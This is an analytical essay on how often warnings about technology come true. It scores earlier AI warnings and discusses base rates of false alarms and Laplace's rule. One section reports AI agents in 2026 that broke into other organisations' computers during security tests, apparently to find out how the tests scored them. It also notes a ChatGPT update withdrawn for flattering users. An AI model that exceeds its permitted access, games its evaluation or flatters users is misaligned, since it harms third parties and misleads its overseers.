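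On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped calm him. The people who gave these accounts were recalling the event decades later, and they disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

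These incidents show that a war could start by mistake, but they are little help in estimating how likely that was. If there were ten serious incidents and each had a 2% chance of leading to war, the chance that at least one would do so was 18%. If each had a 0.1% chance, the total was 1%. People can therefore interpret the same record as luck or as evidence that safeguards worked.

The long peace between nuclear powers doesn't settle the question either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which ended the American monopoly. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is a constant *p*, the chance of getting through the 77 years since then without one is (1 − *p*)^77.

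| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3% | 10% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.03% | Over 99.9% |

The record practically rules out a constant 10% annual risk of war. But it is only twice as likely under a 0.1% annual risk as under a 1% risk, so it barely helps to choose between them. That difference matters over a century, when a 0.1% annual risk makes war fairly unlikely and a 1% risk makes it more likely than not. The evidence is weaker still if a war would have left few people alive to examine the record.

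The danger of nuclear war was real (about 90% confidence), and governments acted on it. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, and the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. These measures probably lowered the risk, but we have no Cold War without them for comparison. The chance that they prevented a war is close to 50%, because at a yearly risk of 1% or less, the world might well have avoided one without them.

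## How earlier warnings about AI turned out

Warnings about AI are easier to check than the Bavarian doctors' supposed report on railways, because most of the original texts are online. Many are more cautious than people remember. Someone writes that a system "could" cause harm, or will unless companies take precautions, and a few years later people recall a firm prediction that failed.

### GPT-2

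In early 2019 OpenAI had a program called GPT-2 that wrote paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. On familiar subjects it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would hold back the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam as possible malicious uses.

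OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement gave no date, probability or scale for the harm it warned about. OpenAI wrote of its decision to withhold the full model that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". This was milder than the claim people often remember, that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

OpenAI first released a version of GPT-2 that was 8% of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

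The delay probably didn't prevent much harm. Other developers released larger language models during those nine months, and anyone has been able to download the full GPT-2 since. If GPT-2 had been seriously dangerous, the danger should then have become visible, as with gene-splicing after its rules were relaxed, but nobody has publicly traced a large disinformation campaign to it. In May 2024, however, OpenAI reported that five covert influence campaigns had used its newer models, though none had gained much of an audience. The uses described in the warning did become common several years later, so it is fairer to call the warning early than wrong.

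### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and said that AI was amplifying false information that "could destabilize societies". Many people expected deepfakes (realistic fake recordings and images made with AI) to disrupt that year's elections. In *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024), the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote that such material "will definitely impact the 2024 election", but that nobody knew by how much.

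In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case on a worldwide list kept by the magazine WIRED. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive anyone. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice to read out messages he had typed. Another four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 political deceptions.

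Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. One video on the list turned out to have used a hired actor and no AI. In the American election, fakes made without AI, such as misleadingly edited videos, were about seven times as common as AI fakes.

The best-known deepfake was a phone message that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, its maker said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. Regulators fined the political consultant behind it $6 million, and nobody repeated the trick on that scale.

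The study's list of known deepfakes leaves out any that nobody detected, and the cost of a fake doesn't measure how many votes it changed. A few hundred dollars per fake is also a real obstacle for someone who wants ten thousand different ones. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the hard part has always been getting false material to people who will believe it, rather than making it, and that those people mostly agree with it already. They had predicted a small effect, so they had something to gain from this result, but anyone can check the list.

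Preventive action doesn't explain the outcome well. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the American campaign, but this wouldn't have hindered anyone using free image or voice software. The fear that deepfakes would destabilise societies in 2024 was therefore a false alarm. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* had likewise argued that people were overestimating AI's influence on results. Farid's statement was probably true, since one researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed to have stirred up partisan hostility. But a claim that AI will have some effect, however small, could hardly have been false.

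### Novices in the laboratory

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and now runs Anthropic, warned a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI might help people misuse biology. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) wrote that the systems of the time could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a "substantial risk" that AI systems would fill in all of them within two to three years, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

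The passage Fox News quoted doesn't contain this condition. It also differs from the written testimony in other ways, so Amodei may have left out the condition himself when he spoke.

The two to three years in Amodei's warning ended between July 2025 and July 2026. At the start of that period, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, were running the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of work. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, including growing cells and producing a harmless virus. Together the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers,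 so the trial came close to testing Amodei's warning in the absence of safeguards.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. They overestimated both groups and expected AI to make a large difference, which didn't appear.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded and 55% of the other group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

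So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The tasks were also easier than a real project, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. More practised users might have benefited more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

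*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a later study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on tasks done entirely on a computer. The ratio alone doesn't show how accurate either group was, but the contrast with the laboratory is plausible, since a chatbot can't supply the manual skill that lab work requires.

Mid-2025 models evidently couldn't fill in every missing step for a beginner. Nobody has published a similar laboratory trial of 2026 models, so it's still unclear whether Amodei's warning was correct, even though its date has passed. The absence of an attack wouldn't prove the warning wrong, because it was about what could happen without guardrails, and companies have since added some.

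### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* reported Amodei's best-known warning, that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. The quoted words are Axios's paraphrase, not a direct quotation from Amodei.

The first half of the claim will be hard to score because nobody defined an entry-level white-collar job. The unemployment half is easier to score. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and the labour force is about 170 million people, so reaching even 10% would take roughly ten million more unemployed people. That could still happen in time, since US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in under two years after December 2007.

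Evidence from Amodei's own company so far goes against his warning. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees no significant effect of AI on the American labour market yet, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. McCrory found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks people often automate with Anthropic's model Claude, compared with other workers. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027, but he accepts that firms have been hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI.

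Amodei has also changed his emphasis several times. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May 2026 he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the other 10% and become far more productive. In June he was again warning of lasting job losses. Forecasters should score the claim he made in May 2025, because otherwise he could be credited with whichever version came true. That claim is unresolved, with little sign so far of it coming true.

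### Kokotajlo's picture of 2026

In August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, published an essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*. It forecast, year by year, enormous models, wild public excitement and capable AI assistants.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kokotajlo about most of AI's future, but they call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". His predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded in a podcast discussion with one of them. For example, he had expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to help split the internet into separate political camps.

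The difference probably arose because technical progress had been following trends that a careful person could extend. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold each year, while the methods became about twice as efficient. No such trend exists for how millions of people will respond to a new tool. Kokotajlo's essay is also famous because it did well, so most technical forecasts from 2021 may not look as good.

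### Flattering chatbots

Few people had predicted that flattering chatbots would encourage delusions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the chatbot agree with users too readily. That October the company estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people.

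This figure doesn't show that chatbots made anyone ill. A group of 800 million people will include many with psychosis whatever software they use, and OpenAI couldn't observe how the same people would have fared without ChatGPT. Doctors have described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with a chatbot, but no one knows how often the chatbot was the cause.

A few people did warn that chatbots could cause delusions. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that brief exposure to it "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the possibility again in 2023. But this risk was missing from the lists that politicians heard. In his testimony that year, Amodei named privacy, copyright, bias, accuracy and misinformation as short-term risks, and didn't mention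 delusions.

### Agents that acted without permission

Amodei and five colleagues had published a more technical warning, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in 2016. They described how a system might find unintended ways to score well on whatever its designers measured, or cause damage while pursuing its goal. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents had acted on other organisations' computers without permission.

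In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their security skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Their actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scoring them, which is close to what the 2016 paper described. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems.

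The measured damage is small, and the Morris worm reached far more machines than these agents did. People were also partly to blame, because Anthropic had set up its tests wrongly and the agents in both cases had been told to attack other targets. An AI office assistant that broke into a bank unprompted would be a much more surprising failure.

The warning was still right about the kind of behaviour, and it may have come true sooner than expected. In 2023 Amodei classed problems with controlling autonomous systems as "long-term", further off than the two to three years he gave for biological risks. The incidents came to light three years later. Nothing has yet happened on the scale of the worst outcome in that group, a threat to humanity as a whole.

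### Verdicts

| Warning | Deadline | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam (2019) | None | Little known misuse of GPT-2, more of later models | Early |
| AI fakes could destabilise societies during the 2024 elections | About 2025 | Few known cases, most of them easy to copy without AI | Wrong |
| AI misinformation would have some effect on the 2024 American election | November 2024 | Some effect likely, size unknown | Right, but almost bound to be |
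| Without guardrails, AI might fill in every missing step in misusing biology (2023) | July 2026 | Little help to novices in a 2025 laboratory trial, no trial of newer models | Open |
| Kokotajlo's picture of 2026 (2021) | 2026 | Technology close to his description, society not | Partly right |
| AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% (2025) | May 2030 | Unemployment at 4.2% in June 2026 | Open |
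| AI systems might pursue their goals in harmful, unintended ways (2016) | None | Several intrusions in 2026, with limited damage | Right, on a small scale |

Some of these verdicts depend on how charitably one reads the warning. The GPT-2 announcement would be wrong if it were a claim about that one model, and the biology warning would be wrong if its deadline had been the end of 2025.

### The charge of crying wolf

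In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, told a panel that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". This would be a serious objection if the advocates had predicted that those systems would end the world.

An open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and a short statement that May compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither predicted that an existing model would cause a catastrophe, and neither gave a date. Asking for precautions against a small chance of disaster is also different from predicting one. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave a timeframe for AI surpassing people when he said in 2023 that it might become smarter than them in five to 20 years. That forecast can't be called late before 2043.

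Safety advocates have made some mistakes of this kind. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed strict checks that would have applied to models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations. Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download, and no disaster followed. Setting a threshold is different from making a forecast, but people who set one too low should admit it and raise it, or others will reasonably trust their next threshold less.

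The reply to Roose also has a drawback. If every warning is about future systems, no released system can ever be evidence against it. Such warnings have so far been neither confirmed nor refuted. The people who make them could fix this by also predicting smaller, earlier events, with dates. In 2023, a good prediction would have been that AI agents would break into other people's computers.

It also makes little sense to judge everyone who has worried about AI by a single shared record. Many of the people who warned about election deepfakes study misinformation and have never claimed that AI might kill everyone, so their mistake is weak evidence about the judgement of people who have. Amodei's record is more useful, because he has signed several warnings over a decade. Critics accuse him of exaggerating the dangers to advertise his products. So far none of his warnings has clearly failed,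 but none has come true on the scale he feared.

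## Counting true warnings and false alarms

Seven verdicts on AI are too few for a base rate, so a forecaster needs a larger collection of warnings. Several people have compiled such collections, with very different results. Popular collections of old newspaper clippings contain almost nothing but false alarms, while a study of 88 supposed false alarms confirmed only four. Most of the difference comes from how the compilers chose their cases and what they counted as false.

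### 31 health alarms

Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, examined 31 warnings about the health risks of technologies, including fluoridated water, the insecticide DDT, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. He took them from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless about public controversies between 1948 and 1971. He wanted old cases because later research had changed the verdict on many of them, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank that published Mazur's book. He judged 18 warnings true and 13 (42%) false.

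Using a list that Lawless had compiled made it harder for Mazur to pick cases that suited his argument. But Lawless collected controversies, so his list leaves out warnings that nobody noticed. Mazur also had to classify every alarm as true or false, including the one about cyclamate, an artificial sweetener that the United States banned in 1969, although other researchers consider the evidence unsettled. With only 31 cases, the real share of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 59%, even if the cases were a random sample of all health alarms.

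### 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act on a plausible danger before it is fully proven, say it leads to a lot of needless regulation. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner examined this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, and found 88. Most came from a handful of books, including several by critics of regulation.

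They counted a case as a false positive only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that there was no risk. Hansen and Tickner's later chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, gives the category of every case.

| Category | What it means | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain | 28 |
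| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones | 32 |
| Unregulated alarm | No government acted | MMR vaccine and autism | 11 |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics considered one danger and overlooked another | Nuclear power | 7 |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one danger could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat | 6 |
| False positive | A government acted against a danger that wasn't there | Saccharin | 4 |

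The four false positives were warning labels on saccharin, American reluctance to approve irradiated food, the 1976 mass vaccination against swine flu, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a leaf disease returned. Only the alarms about saccharin and irradiation were about the dangers of a technology.

### Three ways to count the same cases

Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so most people would call that scare a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner exclude it because no government stopped the vaccinations. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of over-regulation, but a forecaster who wants to know how often warnings are true needs a different count. The next table applies three rules to Hansen and Tickner's categories. The 13 cases in the "too narrow" and "trade-off" categories don't count as false under any of the rules.

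| Rule | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only needless regulation is false, as in Hansen and Tickner | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Unregulated alarms are also false, and undecided cases are left out | 15 | 56 | 27% |
| Unregulated alarms and undecided cases are all false | 47 | 88 | 53% |

The higher figures wrongly count some warnings as false alarms. The 11 unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The undecided cases include BSE, although its human form has killed more than 170 people in Britain. They also include mobile phones, which probably don't cause brain cancer, according to a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization. The undecided cases are therefore a mixture, and counting them all as false or all as true is a guess.

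The list contains only alarms that someone had already dismissed, so none of these percentages is a base rate for warnings in general. Such a list should have an unusually high share of false alarms, yet 28 of the 88, nearly a third, turned out to be real risks, if Hansen and Tickner classified them correctly.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disputed how Hansen and colleagues identified false positives. He objected that they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as known causes. They also took an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. By such criteria, he wrote, even a nonexistent risk could count as "real", which might explain why they found so few false positives.

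Hansen and Tickner's standards look uneven. They require 67% confidence to call a danger absent, but set no such figure for calling it real. They also ignore how large the danger was. They count acid rain as a real risk because it damaged sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. But the government research they cite reported no known harm to most forests, so anyone who predicted the death of America's forests was exaggerating.

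Hansen and colleagues replied to Cox in the same journal. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently. They say their method is open enough for others to repeat, and that 88 cases are enough to support the main finding. But if the criteria favour classifying cases as "real", a large number of cases won't correct that bias.

If half of the 28 risks classed as real should have been classed as undecided, the number of false positives would still be four, but the share of false alarms under the second rule would rise from 27% to 36%. If that half were false alarms, the share would be 52%. Cox's criticism therefore matters when estimating how often warnings are true, even if it barely changes the count of proven regulatory mistakes.

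Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced because false positives are rare compared with ignored warnings. But they never made a comparable count of ignored warnings. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, by Harremoës and colleagues, covered only ignored early warnings. Its editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. Epidemiologists have had a similar argument. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* argues that critics who called the field especially prone to false positives gave few examples and overlooked the dangers it had missed.

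| Collection | Who chose the cases | What counts as false | Undecided cases | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur | Lawless, from public controversies | No real threat to health | None, since every case got a verdict | 42% |
| Hansen and Tickner | People alleging needless regulation | A government acted and the danger was absent | A separate category, not counted as false | 5% |
| Popular lists of panics | People looking for foolish predictions | The predicted disaster hasn't happened | Usually counted as false | Nearly 100% |
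| First volume of case studies | Editors looking for ignored warnings | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0% |

Popular lists such as the Pessimists Archive collect clippings that look silly today, so they are unlikely to include an old warning about asbestos. James Lewis's claim that every panic turned out to be wrong has the same problem, because a warning that turned out to be right no longer seems like a panic.

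The two careful studies disagree about individual cases. In 1959 the US government announced that some cranberries contained traces of a weedkiller that could cause cancer. Resources calls this a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner call it undecided. They attribute seven of the 88 alleged false alarms to Mazur and accept none of them as false alarms.

### Warnings that nobody heeded, and disasters that nobody predicted

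Sorting technologies by whether anyone of note warned about them, and by whether they did severe harm, shows what all these collections leave out.

| | Severe harm | No severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody of note warned | Asbestos, leaded petrol | Saccharin (false alarm), most of the feared ozone loss (averted harm) |
| Nobody of note warned | Arsenic in Bangladesh's wells | The zip fastener and most other inventions |

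In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. Britain introduced dust controls in some factories in the early 1930s but didn't ban asbestos completely until 1999. Asbestos still kills about 5,000 people a year in Britain because the diseases it causes take decades to develop.

In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, correctly predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. The United States banned it for ordinary cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

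From the 1970s, aid agencies and the government of Bangladesh encouraged villagers to sink wells so that they could stop drinking dirty surface water, and millions of wells were sunk. The usual water tests didn't include arsenic, which occurs naturally in the ground there. Apparently no prominent scientist had warned about it, though we can't be certain that nobody did, because a forgotten report may still be in an archive. By 2000, researchers estimated that between 35 million and 77 million people were at risk of drinking contaminated water.

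There are good collections of ignored warnings, but no good counts of them. The European Environment Agency describes cases in which people misread or ignored scientific evidence and delayed acting. A review of Mazur's book in the journal Choice noted that no comparable study existed of warnings that attracted little attention and later proved true. The former White House official Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy wrote a book about people whose warnings were ignored. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2018) thought they had chosen their cases better than most, but wasn't convinced that they had explained how.

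A warning can be informative even if most warnings are false, but showing this requires data on the technologies nobody warned about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people warn about 100 of 1,000 new technologies. Ten of those 100 do severe harm, and so do nine of the other 900. Then 90% of the warnings are false alarms, but a technology that prompted a warning is ten times as likely to do severe harm as one that didn't. Nobody warned about nine of the 19 technologies that did severe harm. Someone who studied only the 100 warnings would learn the false-alarm rate but not the other two facts.

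A high rate of false alarms may be desirable. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) explains why the body so often produces pain, coughing or anxiety when there is no danger. These responses usually do little harm, while failing to respond to a real danger can be fatal. By the same reasoning, if a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £100 million, it is worth taking whenever the danger has more than a 1% chance of being real. Most such precautions could turn out to be unnecessary without anyone having made a mistake.

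This works only if the response is cheap, and the American response to swine flu wasn't. In January 1976 a new flu strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom died. It resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser proposed stockpiling the vaccine until the danger was clearer, but the minutes of the meeting record no real discussion of the proposal.

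About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December. Between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million of the unvaccinated. Although the epidemic never came, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was wrong, given what scientists knew at the time, and they point out that it led to a national system for monitoring disease.

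### Signs of a true warning

Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones. The most useful was the source. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at established institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared alone were also more likely to be true than those that appeared when the news was already full of other health threats.

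Resources reports that warnings hyped by journalists or their sources were no more or less likely to be true than the rest. Frequent headlines about a danger are therefore no reason to believe or dismiss it.

The finding about sources rests on few cases. Suppose that scientists issued 15 of the 31 warnings and were right about 12, while other people issued 16 and were right about six. (The totals match Mazur's, but the split is invented.) Scientists would have been right 80% of the time and the others 38%, a ratio of 2.1. Changing one verdict in each group could reduce the ratio to 1.7. Mazur also used the same cases to find the pattern and to support it, so it needs testing on new ones.

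It would have misled people about some important dangers. Mazur classes Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* made DDT notorious, as a journalist and citizen, although she had scientific training. Her warning also wasn't isolated, since it came soon after the cranberry scare and the thalidomide disaster. DDT did harm wildlife, though it's much less certain whether it causes cancer in people. Lucy Deane, who was right about asbestos, was a government official.

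### Health scares and the collapse of society

Most of the cases in both studies concern products or pollutants that might make people ill. They are a reasonable reference class for a claim that chatbots worsen delusions, because doctors can count patients and compare people who use chatbots with people who don't. They are much less useful for judging whether AI could destroy civilisation. Hansen and Tickner's list includes two global dangers, ozone loss and global warming, both of which they classify as real, but nobody can estimate a rate from two cases that critics chose.

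Evidence about health risks also tends to arrive gradually, before the worst harm. Researchers can feed saccharin to rats or study the first workers to fall ill, then test the suspected mechanism. Smaller failures of the same kind might precede a collapse, such as blackouts before a permanent loss of power, but they might not. And, as with nuclear war, only survivors can examine the record, so every past prediction of human extinction must look like a false alarm, however large the risk was.

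Mazur's test of the source is hard to apply to AI, because scientists who warn about future systems are making forecasts rather than reporting something they have observed, as a university laboratory does when it reports tumours in rats. Many of these scientists also work for companies that build the systems. They may know more than outsiders, but they have a financial interest, and a category designed for independent researchers in the 1950s doesn't fit them well. Many warnings about AI also appear at the same time, which counts slightly against them by Mazur's other sign.

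### The missing dataset

Nobody appears to have published a systematic dataset of predicted technological catastrophes. Building one would require two separate samples. To find out how often warnings came true, researchers could choose random dates between, say, 1850 and 1990 and record every warning about a technology in a fixed set of newspapers and scientific journals. To find out how often disasters came without a warning, they could use records of deaths and losses to list severe harms from technology, then search for earlier warnings.

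| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The original words, date and place of publication | Later accounts drop conditions or invent the warning altogether |
| The mechanism, size and deadline of the harm | A prediction without these may be impossible to score |
| Who gave the warning, and whether they built, sold or opposed the technology | To test whether the source matters |
| The reasons given at the time | To separate an argument from a vague unease |
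| What people did in response, and when | To distinguish averted harms from false alarms |
| What had happened after 25 and 50 years, for the larger and the smaller harm | Evidence changes, and a warning can be right about only one of them |
| How confident the judges are, with "undecided" as a possible answer | To let readers apply their own rules |

The people who assess a warning's reasoning should not know whether the warning came true, because a failed prediction looks badly argued in hindsight. At least two people should judge each outcome independently, and the researchers should publish any disagreements between them. This wouldn't remove the subjectivity Cox complained about, but it would show how much there was.

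Researchers would need a large sample of warnings. If one in 50 were true, they would have to collect about 500 to find ten true ones, and even ten would be too few to reliably compare scientists' warnings with campaigners'.

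## Turning the record into a probability

Until someone builds that dataset, forecasters have to work with small samples, where a simple percentage can be absurd. If none of the first three warnings about a technology came true, the share of true warnings is 0%, but the fourth could still come true.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way round this problem. If *s* out of *n* past cases had some outcome, the probability that the next case will have it is:

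(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This formula gives the share of warnings that came true after adding two imaginary cases, one true and one false. Laplace assumed that before we see any cases, every underlying rate *r* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the rate is *r*, the probability of seeing *s* true warnings and *n* − *s* false ones is proportional to *r*^*s* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *s*). Averaging all the possible rates, weighted by these probabilities, gives the formula.

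Allan Mazur judged 18 of 31 health warnings true, so the rule gives 19/33, or about 58%, for the next one. No announcement that a technology would end civilisation has come true. If there have been 10 of them, the rule gives 1/12, or about 8%, and if there have been 50 it gives 1/52, or about 2%. (Nobody has made a proper count, so 10 and 50 are only illustrations.)

Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2 before any cases have been observed, which Davidson (2021) identifies as its main flaw in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. The rule would have given the first prediction of the end of civilisation an even chance of coming true. Davidson wanted to estimate the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2036. When he counted each year since the field was founded in 1956 as a failed attempt, the rule gave 20%, which he thought much too high.

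He replaced the even chance with a starting probability of 1 in *X*. In the simplest version of his method, the probability after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + *X*), and Laplace's rule is the special case where *X* is 2. With *X* at 300, his answer for 2036 fell to 4%. Applying the same formula to announcements of the end of civilisation gives:

| Chance given to the first announcement | After 10 false alarms | After 50 false alarms |
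|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 8% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A forecaster who starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 barely changes her estimate after 50 false alarms, because she expected them. The 2% estimate therefore applies to the few people who had no opinion beforehand.

### Choosing the reference class

The choice of cases affects the probability more than the formula does. For Mazur's warnings, applying Laplace's rule changes the raw share that came true by less than one percentage point, but using a different collection of cases can change it by more than fifty percentage points.

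| Reference class | True warnings | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Health warnings that Mazur judged | 18 of 31 | 58% |
| Alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner sorted | 28 of 88 | 32% |
| Announced ends of civilisation, short list | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| Announced ends of civilisation, long list | 0 of 50 | 2% |

The last two rows could describe the same history. One compiler might count every book that predicted nuclear annihilation as a separate warning, while another might count them all as one. Both rules are reasonable, but one gives an answer four times as high as the other.

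Davidson had the same trouble when he decided what to count as an attempt to build AI. Counting calendar years gave him a central estimate of 4%, counting years of work by researchers gave 8%, and counting increases in computing power gave 15%. His overall estimate was 8%, but he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were to succeeding, so these estimates were only starting points for a forecast.

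The reference class should match the harm that the announcement describes. It also helps to choose the class before looking at its success rate, because otherwise a forecaster can easily keep trying classes until one gives the expected answer. If two classes seem reasonable, the forecaster should report both results.

### Counting disasters instead of warnings

Counting disasters, whether or not anyone predicted them, gives a rate per year. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, did this in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and found 11 events since 1500 that had killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. That is a rate of about 2% a year, which makes the chance of at least one such event in any ten years about 18%.

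His draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists the events:

| Type | Events since 1500 | Deadliest, with the share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|
| Famine | 6 | Deccan famine in India, 1630–32 (1.4%) |
| Epidemic | 3 | Influenza, 1918–20 (2.2%) |
| War | 2 | Second World War (3.1%) |
| Technological accident | 0 | – |

None of the 11 was a technological accident, but technology contributed to several of them. Armies fought both world wars with industrial weapons, and European ships brought the smallpox that caused Mexico's epidemic of 1519–20. Steinhardt concludes that technology doesn't seem to have been the direct cause of most human catastrophes, though it could be in a large nuclear war.

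None of the 11 disasters was a technological accident, so by Laplace's rule the chance that the next disaster will be a technological accident is 1/13, or about 8%. Multiplying this by the 18% chance of a disaster in the next ten years gives a rough estimate of 1.4% for a disaster caused by a technological accident in that period. The flaw that Davidson found in the rule probably makes this estimate too high for a typical technology.

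The 2% rate is uncertain. Many of the older death tolls are guesses, and Steinhardt found suspiciously few disasters in the centuries with the poorest records, so the list probably misses some. A few events are also close to the threshold. The Chinese famine of 1959–61 isn't among the 11, but the higher estimates of its death toll exceed 30 million, which was about 1% of the world's population at the time.

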